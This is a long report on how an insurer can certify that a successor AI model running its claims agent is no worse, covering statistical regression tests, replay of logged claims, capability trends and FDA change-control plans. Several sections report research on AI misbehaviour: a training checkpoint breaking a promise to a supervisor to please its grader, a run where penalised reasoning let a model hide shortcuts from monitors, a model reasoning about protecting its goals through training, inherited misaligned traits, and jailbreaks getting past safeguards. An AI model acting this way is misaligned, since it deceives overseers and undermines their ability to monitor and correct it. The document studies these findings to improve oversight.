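Agents take many steps, so they can vary even more. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran six agent configurations ten times each on a software repair benchmark, and scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs but only 12 of them every time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54% of the variance in its agents' scores to run-to-run noise.

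Some newer agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 computer tasks five times. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times and six tasks never. But 250 attempts are far too few to detect a variation that affects one claim in 10,000.

Random variation can look like harm from an update. If a version decides a given claim correctly with probability q, independently on each run, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the next is q(1 − q). At q = 0.9 this is 9%. On 100 such claims, the insurer would see about nine negative flips even if it compared Fable 5 with itself. It should run the old version twice and use the rate of negative flips between those runs as a baseline.

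### Changes outside the declared area

Most updates have a purpose, so some decisions are supposed to change. If the insurer fine-tunes its model to handle storm damage better, it wants different decisions on storm claims and the same decisions as before on theft claims. Usama and Qadir test for this directly. Before training, the developer declares a region of inputs, E, where decisions may change. Leakage is the share of decisions that change outside that region:

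λ(E) = P(old and new decisions differ | the input is outside E)

The developer publishes a hash of the declaration before training, so it can't later redraw the region to fit the changes it finds. It must also report how much of the traffic the region covers, because declaring everything would reduce leakage to zero. Leakage includes improvements, since it measures where behavior changed and not whether the change helped.

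Leakage is measured by comparing the two models' decisions, so the test doesn't need correct answers. The developer runs both versions on fresh inputs from outside the region and records whether each decision changed. The developer may stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which an ordinary statistical test doesn't allow. In a simulation where leakage was exactly at the 2% limit, repeatedly checking an ordinary 95% bound led to 33% of updates being approved, instead of the intended 5%.

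Usama and Qadir use sequential tests, which remain valid however often the developer checks the results. The simpler of their two tests works like a series of bets against the claim that leakage is at or above a limit ε. The developer picks a rate q below ε and starts with a score of 1. Each unchanged decision multiplies the score by (1 − q)/(1 − ε), and each changed decision multiplies it by q/ε. If leakage is exactly ε, the expected multiplier is ε × q/ε + (1 − ε) × (1 − q)/(1 − ε) = 1, and if leakage is higher, it is below 1. In either case, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the developer can certify that leakage is below ε once the score reaches 20, with at most that risk of error.

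With ε = 5% and q = 1%, each unchanged decision raises the score by about 4%, and each changed decision cuts it to a fifth. An update with no leakage passes after 73 inputs, and each changed decision adds about 39 more inputs. Because nobody knows the best q in advance, the actual test averages the scores for several values. The other test tracks an upper bound on leakage and works for every limit at once, but it needs more inputs.

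For the experiment, Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law and news. They updated models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. One update trained the model on medical exam questions and another on legal ones. A third taught it a new rule, to classify science and technology news as business. The table gives the results for their two main models. The last column describes a remedy called anchoring.

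| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the region | Leakage | Share of all changes that fell inside | Net change in accuracy outside, in points | Outside decisions that switched between right and wrong | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
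| Qwen2.5-7B, news rule | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 | 11.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news rule | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 | 23.7% | 2.7% |

Across all runs, when medical, legal and news updates were made with a standard fine-tuning method, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were inside the declared region. For the medical and legal updates, 7–13% of decisions outside the region switched between right and wrong, but net accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points, so a developer who looked only at average accuracy would have noticed almost none of these switches.

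In the training questions for the news update, "business" was always option C and "science and technology" was always option D. The model partly learned to prefer the letter C, and 82–84% of its changed decisions outside the region moved to that option. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, leakage fell to 7.9% for Qwen and 11.4% for Llama, still far above the rate for an unchanged model.

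They also found that a description of an update's subject barely helped predict which outside decisions would change, but a trial run with a quarter of the training usually predicted them well. The most informative quantity was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Across 256 trained variants, leakage rose closely with the average divergence between the old and new models' answer probabilities on outside questions (a rank correlation of 0.94).

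Common precautions, such as training less or mixing in examples of the old model's decisions, either left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. Anchoring targets the divergence itself. During training, the developer shows the new model unlabelled questions and adds a penalty when its answer probabilities differ from the old model's:

training loss = loss on the new task + β × average KL divergence from the old model

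The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable β, all six combinations in the table could be certified at 5% leakage after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions, and the result held on questions Usama and Qadir had set aside. Anchoring also worked on the 72-billion-weight model. It did not reliably reach the limit on a model from a third company, Mistral, and it reduced Qwen's small medical gain.

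The insurer could use anchoring for its own storm fine-tune, but it can't anchor a model the developer trains. A successor such as Fable 5.1 also has no declared region, so any changed decision could be intended.

Run-to-run variation also limits the method. Rerunning an unchanged model in different batches altered 0.4–1.2% of its multiple-choice decisions, so the method can't certify updates at levels much below 1%. On open-ended chat, rerunning the two main models changed the substance of 11% and 21% of answers, and the method couldn't certify any update, even at 10%. The test therefore suits the claims agent's final decision to pay or refer a claim better than its letters to customers.

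An average can also hide large changes in a small area, which is another reason to test each important type of claim separately. One anchored update, which was meant to insert 400 false facts into Qwen, leaked only 5.3% overall but changed 89% of decisions on questions about similar facts.

### Certifying that an update did no harm

Leakage doesn't measure harm, so a no-worse-than claim needs a test that also considers which decision was right. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, starts from the fact that if two versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong. The difference between their error rates therefore comes entirely from the cases on which they disagree:

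|error rate of new − error rate of old| ≤ disagreement rate

If the new and approved versions disagree on fewer than 1% of claims, the error rate can't have risen by as much as one percentage point, so nobody has to check any claims. If they disagree on more, people check a random sample of just the claims on which they disagree. Balachandran's protocol, DISCERN, combines both steps with a sequential test.

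In trials on 785 pairs of old and new models, mostly small classifiers, DISCERN certified 56% of harmless updates to within one point without human labels. Where disagreement was above 1%, it needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when checking cases at random. In the main trials, it detected 98.6% of the updates that raised the error rate by two points or more.

The disagreement rate alone is a poor guide to harm. One kind of harmless update changed up to 5% of decisions, while retraining on data with 30% wrong labels typically changed only 1.5% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Testers must also choose which disagreements to check before they know the outcome. If the insurer checked claims because customers had complained, the estimate would be biased. DISCERN doesn't cover open-ended answers that a judge has to grade.

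Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, require a new version to pass on every slice (important group of cases) and keep the old version if the new one fails on any. *CASPER* (2026) cites a similar argument that regression tests of language models should compare slices, because single cases are too fine a measure and overall averages too coarse.

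Zhang and colleagues also warn against approving an update merely because a test found no significant harm. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. That definition is reasonable for raising an alarm, but using it to decide approval makes it easier to pass with a poor test, because a small or noisy test rarely finds anything significant. Suppose a drop of up to 5 points is acceptable, the true drop is 20 points, and the test's standard error is 10 points. This version would pass 56% of the time if updates were approved unless the test detected a drop larger than 5 points, but less than 0.1% of the time if approval required evidence that the drop was within 5 points.

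In a simulation with 32 slices, one of them slightly beyond the tolerance, the lenient rule released the harmful version in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. But the strict rule can also block good updates. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to small models that read handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test examples of each digit, it kept the old model every time, even when the replacement was slightly more accurate on average. Passing every slice doesn't rule out negative flips, because corrections within a slice can offset new errors.

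### Rare, severe failures

All these tests have tolerances of about 1–5%, but the claims agent's target is one serious error in 10,000 claims, or one every ten days. A certificate of 5% leakage would allow 50 changed decisions a day. If only one of those 50 were a serious error, the agent would make serious errors at ten times the target rate.

A test without labels can't close this gap. If the insurer only compared the two versions' outputs, they would have to differ on fewer than 1 claim in 10,000 to show that the update had added fewer than 1 serious error per 10,000 claims. In Usama and Qadir's experiment, even an unchanged Qwen model differed from itself about 70 times that often.

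People therefore have to check the disagreements, but they can skip the cases where the two versions agree, which saves most of the work. Suppose that in the 40 days when Fable 5 paid 40,000 claims, it also referred 10,000 to staff. The insurer can replay all 50,000 with Fable 5.1. Where both versions make the same decision, the new one adds no error, even if the claim later turns out to be fraudulent. If staff check every disagreement that could involve a serious error and find none that only Fable 5.1 made, the insurer can use the rule of three to estimate that the rate of added serious errors is below 3/50,000, or about 1 in 17,000 claims.

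This supports the claim that Fable 5.1 is not much worse, but not the stronger claim that it is no worse. To show the stronger claim by counting, the insurer would need errors that one version made and the other avoided. Five serious errors made only by Fable 5, and none made only by Fable 5.1, would be enough, because if the versions were equally good, the chance that all five errors would be Fable 5's is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. But Fable 5's record has no serious errors, so Fable 5.1 can't improve on it.

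A clean replay can still raise c, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose c starts at 0.9, meaning the assessor sees a 10% chance that the update introduced a fault. How far c rises depends on how often the fault would cause a serious error.

| Frequency of the possible fault | Chance that 50,000 claims miss it | c after a clean replay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 claims | 0.7% | 0.999 |
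| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 0.94 |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 0.904 |

The replay is therefore strong evidence against faults that occur near the target rate, but almost no evidence against much rarer ones. If a single rare error could be catastrophic, the approver needs another basis for approval, such as a limit on what the agent can do.

The insurer can learn more about known dangers by testing them more often than they occur in use. Zhao notes that such tests can support an estimate of reliability if the assessor reweights the results by how common each case is in use. Suppose forged invoices make up 1 in 500 claims, and Fable 5.1 rejects all of 3,000 varied forgeries. The insurer can infer that it accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 forgeries of these kinds, so they should cause fewer than 1 bad payment in 500,000 claims. Supporting the same bound with ordinary claims would take 1.5 million without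 an error. The estimate depends on whether the test forgeries resemble real ones, and it doesn't cover methods fraudsters have yet to invent.

### A comparison for the claims agent

Before the test, the insurer should write down its tolerances, the groups of claims it will check separately, and the result that counts as a pass. The plan below assumes that the two versions disagree on 3% of claims and that the insurer cares about eight types of claim.

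| Test | Cases | Human checks | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run Fable 5 twice on the same claims | 2,000 | None | An estimate of run-to-run variation |
| Compare both versions on each type of claim | 1,000 of each type | About 30 for each type | Ordinary errors have risen by less than 2 points in every type |
| Replay the logged claims | 50,000 | Every claim that Fable 5.1 would newly pay or pay more for | Added serious errors are rarer than 1 in 17,000 |
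| Test forged invoices | 3,000 | None, because staff know they are forged | Fable 5.1 accepts fewer than 1 in 1,000 forgeries of known kinds |

If the two runs of Fable 5 differ on 20 of the 2,000 claims, the baseline is 1%, with a 95% range of about 0.6–1.5%. A 3% disagreement between versions would then clearly be more than noise.

For each type of claim, the required number n depends on the disagreement rate ρ and the tolerance ε. If the update has no real effect on accuracy, a standard approximation gives:

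n ≈ (1.645 + 1.96)² × ρ/ε²

The value 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of passing a type that is beyond the tolerance. The value 1.96 gives at least an 80% chance that a harmless update will pass all eight types. With ρ = 0.03 and ε = 0.02, n is about 975. The general formula from Zhang and colleagues, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1, requires about 67,000 claims of each type because it doesn't take into account how often the versions agree. They caution that normal approximations don't automatically give a guarantee for small samples, so 1,000 claims of each type is a minimum. The insurer can take these claims from the replay.

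In the full replay, a 3% disagreement rate means about 1,500 differing decisions. When checking for serious errors, staff can ignore disagreements where Fable 5.1 would pay less than Fable 5 or refer the claim to a person. Many of the remaining disagreements involve claims that Fable 5 referred, which staff have already investigated. If staff check only a random half of the relevant disagreements and find no serious error, the bound doubles to about 1 in 8,300. If they check all of them and find one serious error, the bound is about 1 in 10,500.

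Forgeries need repeated runs as well. An agent that accepts a particular forgery once in 20 attempts will probably reject it in a single test, but a fraudster can submit similar forgeries until one gets through. The insurer would have to run that forgery about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the agent accept it. It could do this for the 50 most convincing forgeries with 3,000 more runs.

The replay has to use recorded responses from databases and other tools, because the live data will have changed. If Fable 5.1 asks a customer for a photograph that Fable 5 never requested, the log contains no reply, and staff must judge the claim separately or leave it out of the count. The logged claims also come from people who were dealing with Fable 5, and fraudsters may find different weaknesses in Fable 5.1 once it is in service.

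Finally, the insurer must not tune the new version on the claims it will use to decide whether to approve that version. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidate versions were slightly too harmful, and each faced a test with a nominal 5% error rate on its own data. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. If Fable 5.1 fails and the insurer rewrites the agent's prompt, it must test the revised agent on new claims. At 1,250 claims a day, another 50,000 would take 40 days, nearly half of the 12 weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

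## Successors that are more capable or differently trained

A replay tests Fable 5.1 on work that Fable 5 has already done, but an insurer that adopts a stronger model usually wants either fewer mistakes on the same claims or permission to give it harder ones. How much the clean record supports approval depends on which of these the approver has to judge.

If the successor is about as capable as the old model and does the same tasks, the approver only has to infer that nothing important has changed, and a replay tests that inference directly. A cheaper model with similar test scores is one such successor.

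When a more capable successor takes over the same tasks, it's reasonable to assume that it won't make more of the mistakes that come from a lack of ability, such as misreading a repair estimate. But it may cause harm that its predecessor lacked the ability to cause. Suppose an agent could get a doubtful invoice past the fraud filter by rewording its summary of the claim. Fable 5 never did this, but perhaps only because it couldn't work out how.

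If the successor takes on new tasks, the old record contains no examples of them, so the approver has to start again for that part of the work.

The danger in the case of greater ability can be written as a product. For harm that takes ability, the rate per claim is

h = a × d × s

where a is the share of claims on which the model could do the harmful thing, d is the chance that it would do it if it could, and s is the chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Fable 5's 40,000 clean payments support an upper bound on h of about 1 in 13,000. They put no bound on a, d or s alone. Suppose a was 1% for Fable 5 and is 50% for Fable 5.1. Even if the new model has the same tendencies and works behind the same safeguards, the bound rises fiftyfold, to about 1 in 270.

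### How soon ability outgrows a record

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is the time people need for software tasks that the model completes with 50% probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software tasks, double about every 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

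On this trend, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months.

| Period | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 12 weeks, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 1.7 times |
| Five months, the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 | 2.6 times |
| 300 days, the time the agent needs to support an error rate below 1 in 100,000 | 6.7 times |
| One year | 10 times |

Suppose every claim in the agent's record would take an experienced person less than an hour, and the insurer wants it to handle injury claims that take a full working day. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, or about 11 months. With a target of 1 in 100,000, the agent would finish its record on the short claims after about ten months, just before models could attempt the long ones.

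A model fails half the tasks at its horizon, so an insurer that tolerates one serious error in 10,000 can't treat the horizon as a safe limit. The trend in horizons is a better guide to when the insurer will want to extend the agent's work than to how well the agent will do it.

The level of the horizon is also much less certain than its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also don't mean equal progress. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

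AI performance on real work may lag far behind performance on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as those on the companies' own work.

Part of the gap comes from the kind of task, because developers can use automatic checks to train models in coding and mathematics but not where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although the newest models had come closer to the required standard over the past year. Success in claims handling can also be slow to confirm, since a fraud may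 surface months after payment. A successor might therefore become much better at working with the insurer's software but only slightly better at spotting a forgery. The value of a in the formula would then rise while the ordinary error rate hardly fell.

An approver can handle new tasks by splitting the record according to how long a person would need to process each claim. If 39,900 of the clean payments were for claims that take under an hour and 100 were for longer ones, the record supports only the conclusion that the serious-error rate on longer claims is below 3%. The approval can then cover the short claims and leave the long ones under human review, even if the successor scores well on benchmarks.

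### How training changes dispositions

A disposition (d in the formula) is what a model tends to do when it could do several things. An approver can't infer it from a record of good behavior alone, because models can behave well for different reasons, and those reasons could lead them to act differently once circumstances change.

Much of the recent improvement in AI models' abilities comes from reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. These look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

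In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They took checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run OpenAI used to build up its o3 model's abilities, and tested each as follows.

1. They wrote articles and papers in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
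2. They fine-tuned one copy of the checkpoint on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used the style in question.

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

The swap controls for the possibility that documents about a coding style make any model use that style more. This effect appears in both copies, so it cancels out. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader over the other authority.

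The average gap across 14 coding evaluations grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while preferences between authorities other than the grader changed little. The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
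|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise in almost nine cases out of ten when it believed the grader wanted results. An approver who saw only the third column would still have thought it more honest than the early checkpoint.

To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 run included no safety training, so its figures show what more of the same training did to one model rather than how a finished product behaves.

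This is a problem for staged approval, because close human review in the first stage resembles grading. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded will build a good record in that stage and may behave differently when the review is relaxed. It may also recognise a replay as a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, cites Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 increasingly tracked, during training, whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. The claims agent paid its 40,000 claims without sign-off, so its record is better evidence than a supervised trial would be, but that record is of Fable 5's behaviour.

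Training can also make the tools people use to monitor a model less reliable. Many monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

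Suppose the model initially took 1,000 shortcuts in a batch of tasks, and that the 26% rise applies to shortcuts as a whole.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have reported a 10% improvement, while the actual number of shortcuts grew by a quarter. A test at the start would have found that the monitor missed about one shortcut in nine, but by the end it missed more than one in three. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

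If the insurer relies on a monitor that reads the claims agent's reasoning, the approver should ask the developer whether any of the successor's training rewarded or penalised that reasoning. Replaying old claims would not reveal this, but the developer can answer from its training records.

Some relevant traits go unmeasured because nobody has a test for them yet. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this at its release because researchers had not yet built the benchmark that measures it.

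Dispositions can also improve. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. So an approver has no general reason to expect a successor to be worse than its predecessor. The successor still needs testing because a shift in either direction is quite possible, and an approver can't tell from the old record which has happened.

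### Inherited traits

Other experiments suggest that some traits are hard to lose. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

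In another version of the experiment, the numbers came from a model that had become misaligned through the insecure-code training of Betley and colleagues. The researchers filtered out numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, but the model they trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for control models.

The transfer mostly failed when the two models came from different base models (the product of pre-training, before a developer trains it for particular behaviour). A simplified calculation explains why. Let the two models start from the same weights, and suppose that training has moved the first, the teacher, by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from that of the untouched model, the student, by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights.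 A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this step points the same way as Δ, multiply the two:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student that starts from different weights has a different J, so the argument no longer works.

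Developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones, so an ordinary new version may pick up habits from its predecessor that nobody could find by reading the training data. The insurer could cause this itself if it fine-tuned Fable 5.1 on decisions that Fable 5 had written and the two models shared a base.

If Fable 5 is careful with doubtful invoices, a successor that inherits its traits will probably be careful too, which makes the old record more useful to an approver. But a successor can inherit faults just as easily, and comparing the two versions won't reveal a fault they share. For example, Fable 5 accepts a forgery that appears in 1 of every 50,000 claims. If Fable 5.1 accepts it too, the two versions agree, and the replay counts no added error. The no-worse-than claim is then true, but the agent is as vulnerable as before, and the fault could persist through ten successive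 versions that each pass the same comparison.

A model might also help its own traits survive. Højmark and Newman reviewed transcripts of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Their paper, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), reports that the model occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models through training. For example, it considered that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test scenarios didn't mention training.

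GLM-5.3 seemed to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, so that training didn't change those goals, and then act on them afterwards. Højmark and Newman think GLM-5.3's habit probably grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They observed this reasoning but no successful attempt to steer training, so this is weaker evidence of persistence than the owl experiment. It still gives approvers a reason to ask for tests during training, since a finished model that had protected a bad goal could look the same as one that never had it.

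### The case for continuity

A developer could argue that this approach gives too little weight to what is already known about a new model. The successor starts from the same base as the old model, and the same staff train it by the same methods, towards the same written principles, and check it with the same tests. Previous models from this process have behaved well in use by millions of people, and shared weights give a physical reason to expect good traits to carry over. On this view, the approver should consider the record of the whole line of models, much as a hospital trusts a new graduate of a medical school whose earlier graduates were good doctors.

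This is a serious argument, and for a small update it is probably right most of the time. Its parts hold up unevenly, though.

Models that share a base can still differ considerably. According to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* (2026), GLM-5.3 kept the base of GLM-5.2, and Zhipu improved its coding, long agent tasks and cybersecurity mainly by expanding the later training. The early and late o3 checkpoints were even more closely related, since they came from a single run.

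Written principles record what a developer wants, but a model can have that information without acting on it. In the promise experiment, the documents provided to the late checkpoint stated both that the grader rewarded results and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The checkpoint still broke the promise 87% of the time.

Models trained with "the same methods" can also differ in how much training they received. The o3 checkpoints differed in their amount of reinforcement learning, and that was enough to widen the gap from 16 points to 78. Developers are still scaling up this kind of training. Methods that are nominally the same can also differ in practice, as Google's accidental penalty illustrates.

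The developer can fairly reply that safety training comes later and may correct what reinforcement learning does. Højmark and colleagues doubt that it always will, because a model that follows the grader may just learn what the grader rewards in the new situations. They haven't shown this experimentally, since they didn't test a checkpoint before and after safety training. The fall in cheating that Cawley describes supports the developer's reply.

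Continuity therefore gives the approver reason to start out fairly confident that the successor is no worse, especially if the developer has only slightly extended the old training, but it is a weak reason to skip the tests. The approver should be less confident if the developer has changed the base model, greatly increased the reinforcement learning, or changed what the grader could see, and can ask about each of these.

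### Ability, disposition and safeguards

Trust in the claims agent has several parts, and a change of model affects each differently.

| What the approver relies on | Example | After a move to a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do the work | The agent reads repair estimates correctly | Usually holds or improves on the same tasks, and a replay can confirm it; unknown on new tasks |
| Inability to do harm | The agent can't find flaws in the payment software | Weakens with each gain in ability |
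| Disposition | The agent refers a doubtful invoice even when paying it would close the claim sooner | May persist or shift; needs fresh tests and facts about the training |
| Safeguards outside the model | The payment system blocks transfers above $5,000 | Hold if a more capable model can't get round them |
| Safeguards that read the model's output | A monitor checks the agent's written reasons | Need new tests on the new model's output |

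Approvers most easily overlook their reliance on what a model can't do, because nobody had to design that limit. An auditor may have found the payment software secure only in the sense that Fable 5 couldn't break it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's earlier Claude Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete cyberattacks without human help. If the claims agent ran on such a model, the insurer would have to test the cap again, even though it hadn't changed the payment software.

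An organization that switches models can also easily lose the safeguards that the developer built into the old one. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. An insurer that switched suppliers because two models had similar scores could lose protection that it had never listed in its configuration.

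Disposition is the hardest of the formula's three factors to measure, so a cautious approver can assume the worst and set d to 1. If a is 50%, a target of 1 in 10,000 then requires safeguards that stop all but 1 in 5,000 harmful attempts. By the rule of three, the insurer could support that figure with 15,000 varied attempts, all blocked. It can run these within days in a copy of its payment system, with the new model instructed to break the rules. A model that held back in the test would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The method also covers only harmful acts that a safeguard can recognise. The insurer still needs a record of real claims under the new version to assess the risk that the model honestly misjudges a clever forgery.

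## Approving planned changes in advance

An approver can agree to a change, and to the tests the new version must pass, before anyone builds that version, instead of judging it afterwards. If the version passes, the insurer can release it without asking again. A change plan is the document that describes such changes and their tests.

The US has the most developed system of change plans, which covers medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change, which for AI software could mean an application for every retraining. The FDA proposed change plans as an alternative in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations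 for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025 with the same three-part structure, explains how to use them.

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. Plans are optional, according to FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar transcript. They are much narrower than the Precertification pilot, because the FDA reviews the listed changes to one device instead of appraising the company.

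### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each one, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make the change, whether software will make it automatically, and whether every device will get the same update. Suitable changes include:

- better performance after retraining on new data from the same kind of patient
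- new sources of the same input, such as another make of scanner
- better performance for a group of patients the device already covers

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change, from data collection and retraining to evaluation and release. The manufacturer has to keep test data away from the people who train the model, and set the statistical tests and pass marks in advance. The manufacturer also compares the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. A table in the plan links each change to its methods, so a reviewer can spot a change that has no test.

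The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the planned changes. The manufacturer first compares the original device with versions that each have only one of the changes. It then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. For example, a heart monitor might work well with either a cheaper sensor or a model retrained to raise fewer alarms, but miss emergencies with both.

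The FDA reviews the plan along with the device and must find the device safe and effective with every listed change. If the FDA and the manufacturer can't agree on a plan, the FDA may approve the device without one.

### Limits, failures and departures

By law, a planned change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also expects most changes to stay within the device's indications, which are the conditions and patients it is meant for. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions has a plan to extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The manufacturer would need a new application to use heat-sensing cameras or to offer the software directly to patients.

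Good test results don't extend an approved plan to cover a new function. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays so that it also finds collapsed lungs. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the manufacturer must still submit a new application.

If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and not make the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

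A manufacturer also departs from its plan if it makes a planned change using a method the plan doesn't include. In the FDA's example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method to establish the right answers for the test, so it needs a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. A manufacturer doesn't have to make the changes it planned.

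The manufacturer should tell users on the label that the device has a plan for changes and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer adds a description of the change, the evidence for it and the device's current performance. It should leave out planned changes it hasn't made yet, because they could mislead users. Labelling matters even when a change is safe because, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, users learn over time when to trust a system, and a permitted update can make what they have learned out of date.

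The plan has a title and version number, which the FDA cites in its approval letter. A manufacturer can have only one approved plan for a device at a time and generally needs a new application to change the plan. When the manufacturer next applies for any reason, it must summarise the changes it already made under the plan, but the FDA does not intend to review them again.

### From planned change to release

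The FDA's guidance includes an example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms without losing much sensitivity, which is the share of unstable episodes it detects. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so the illustration below uses invented numbers.

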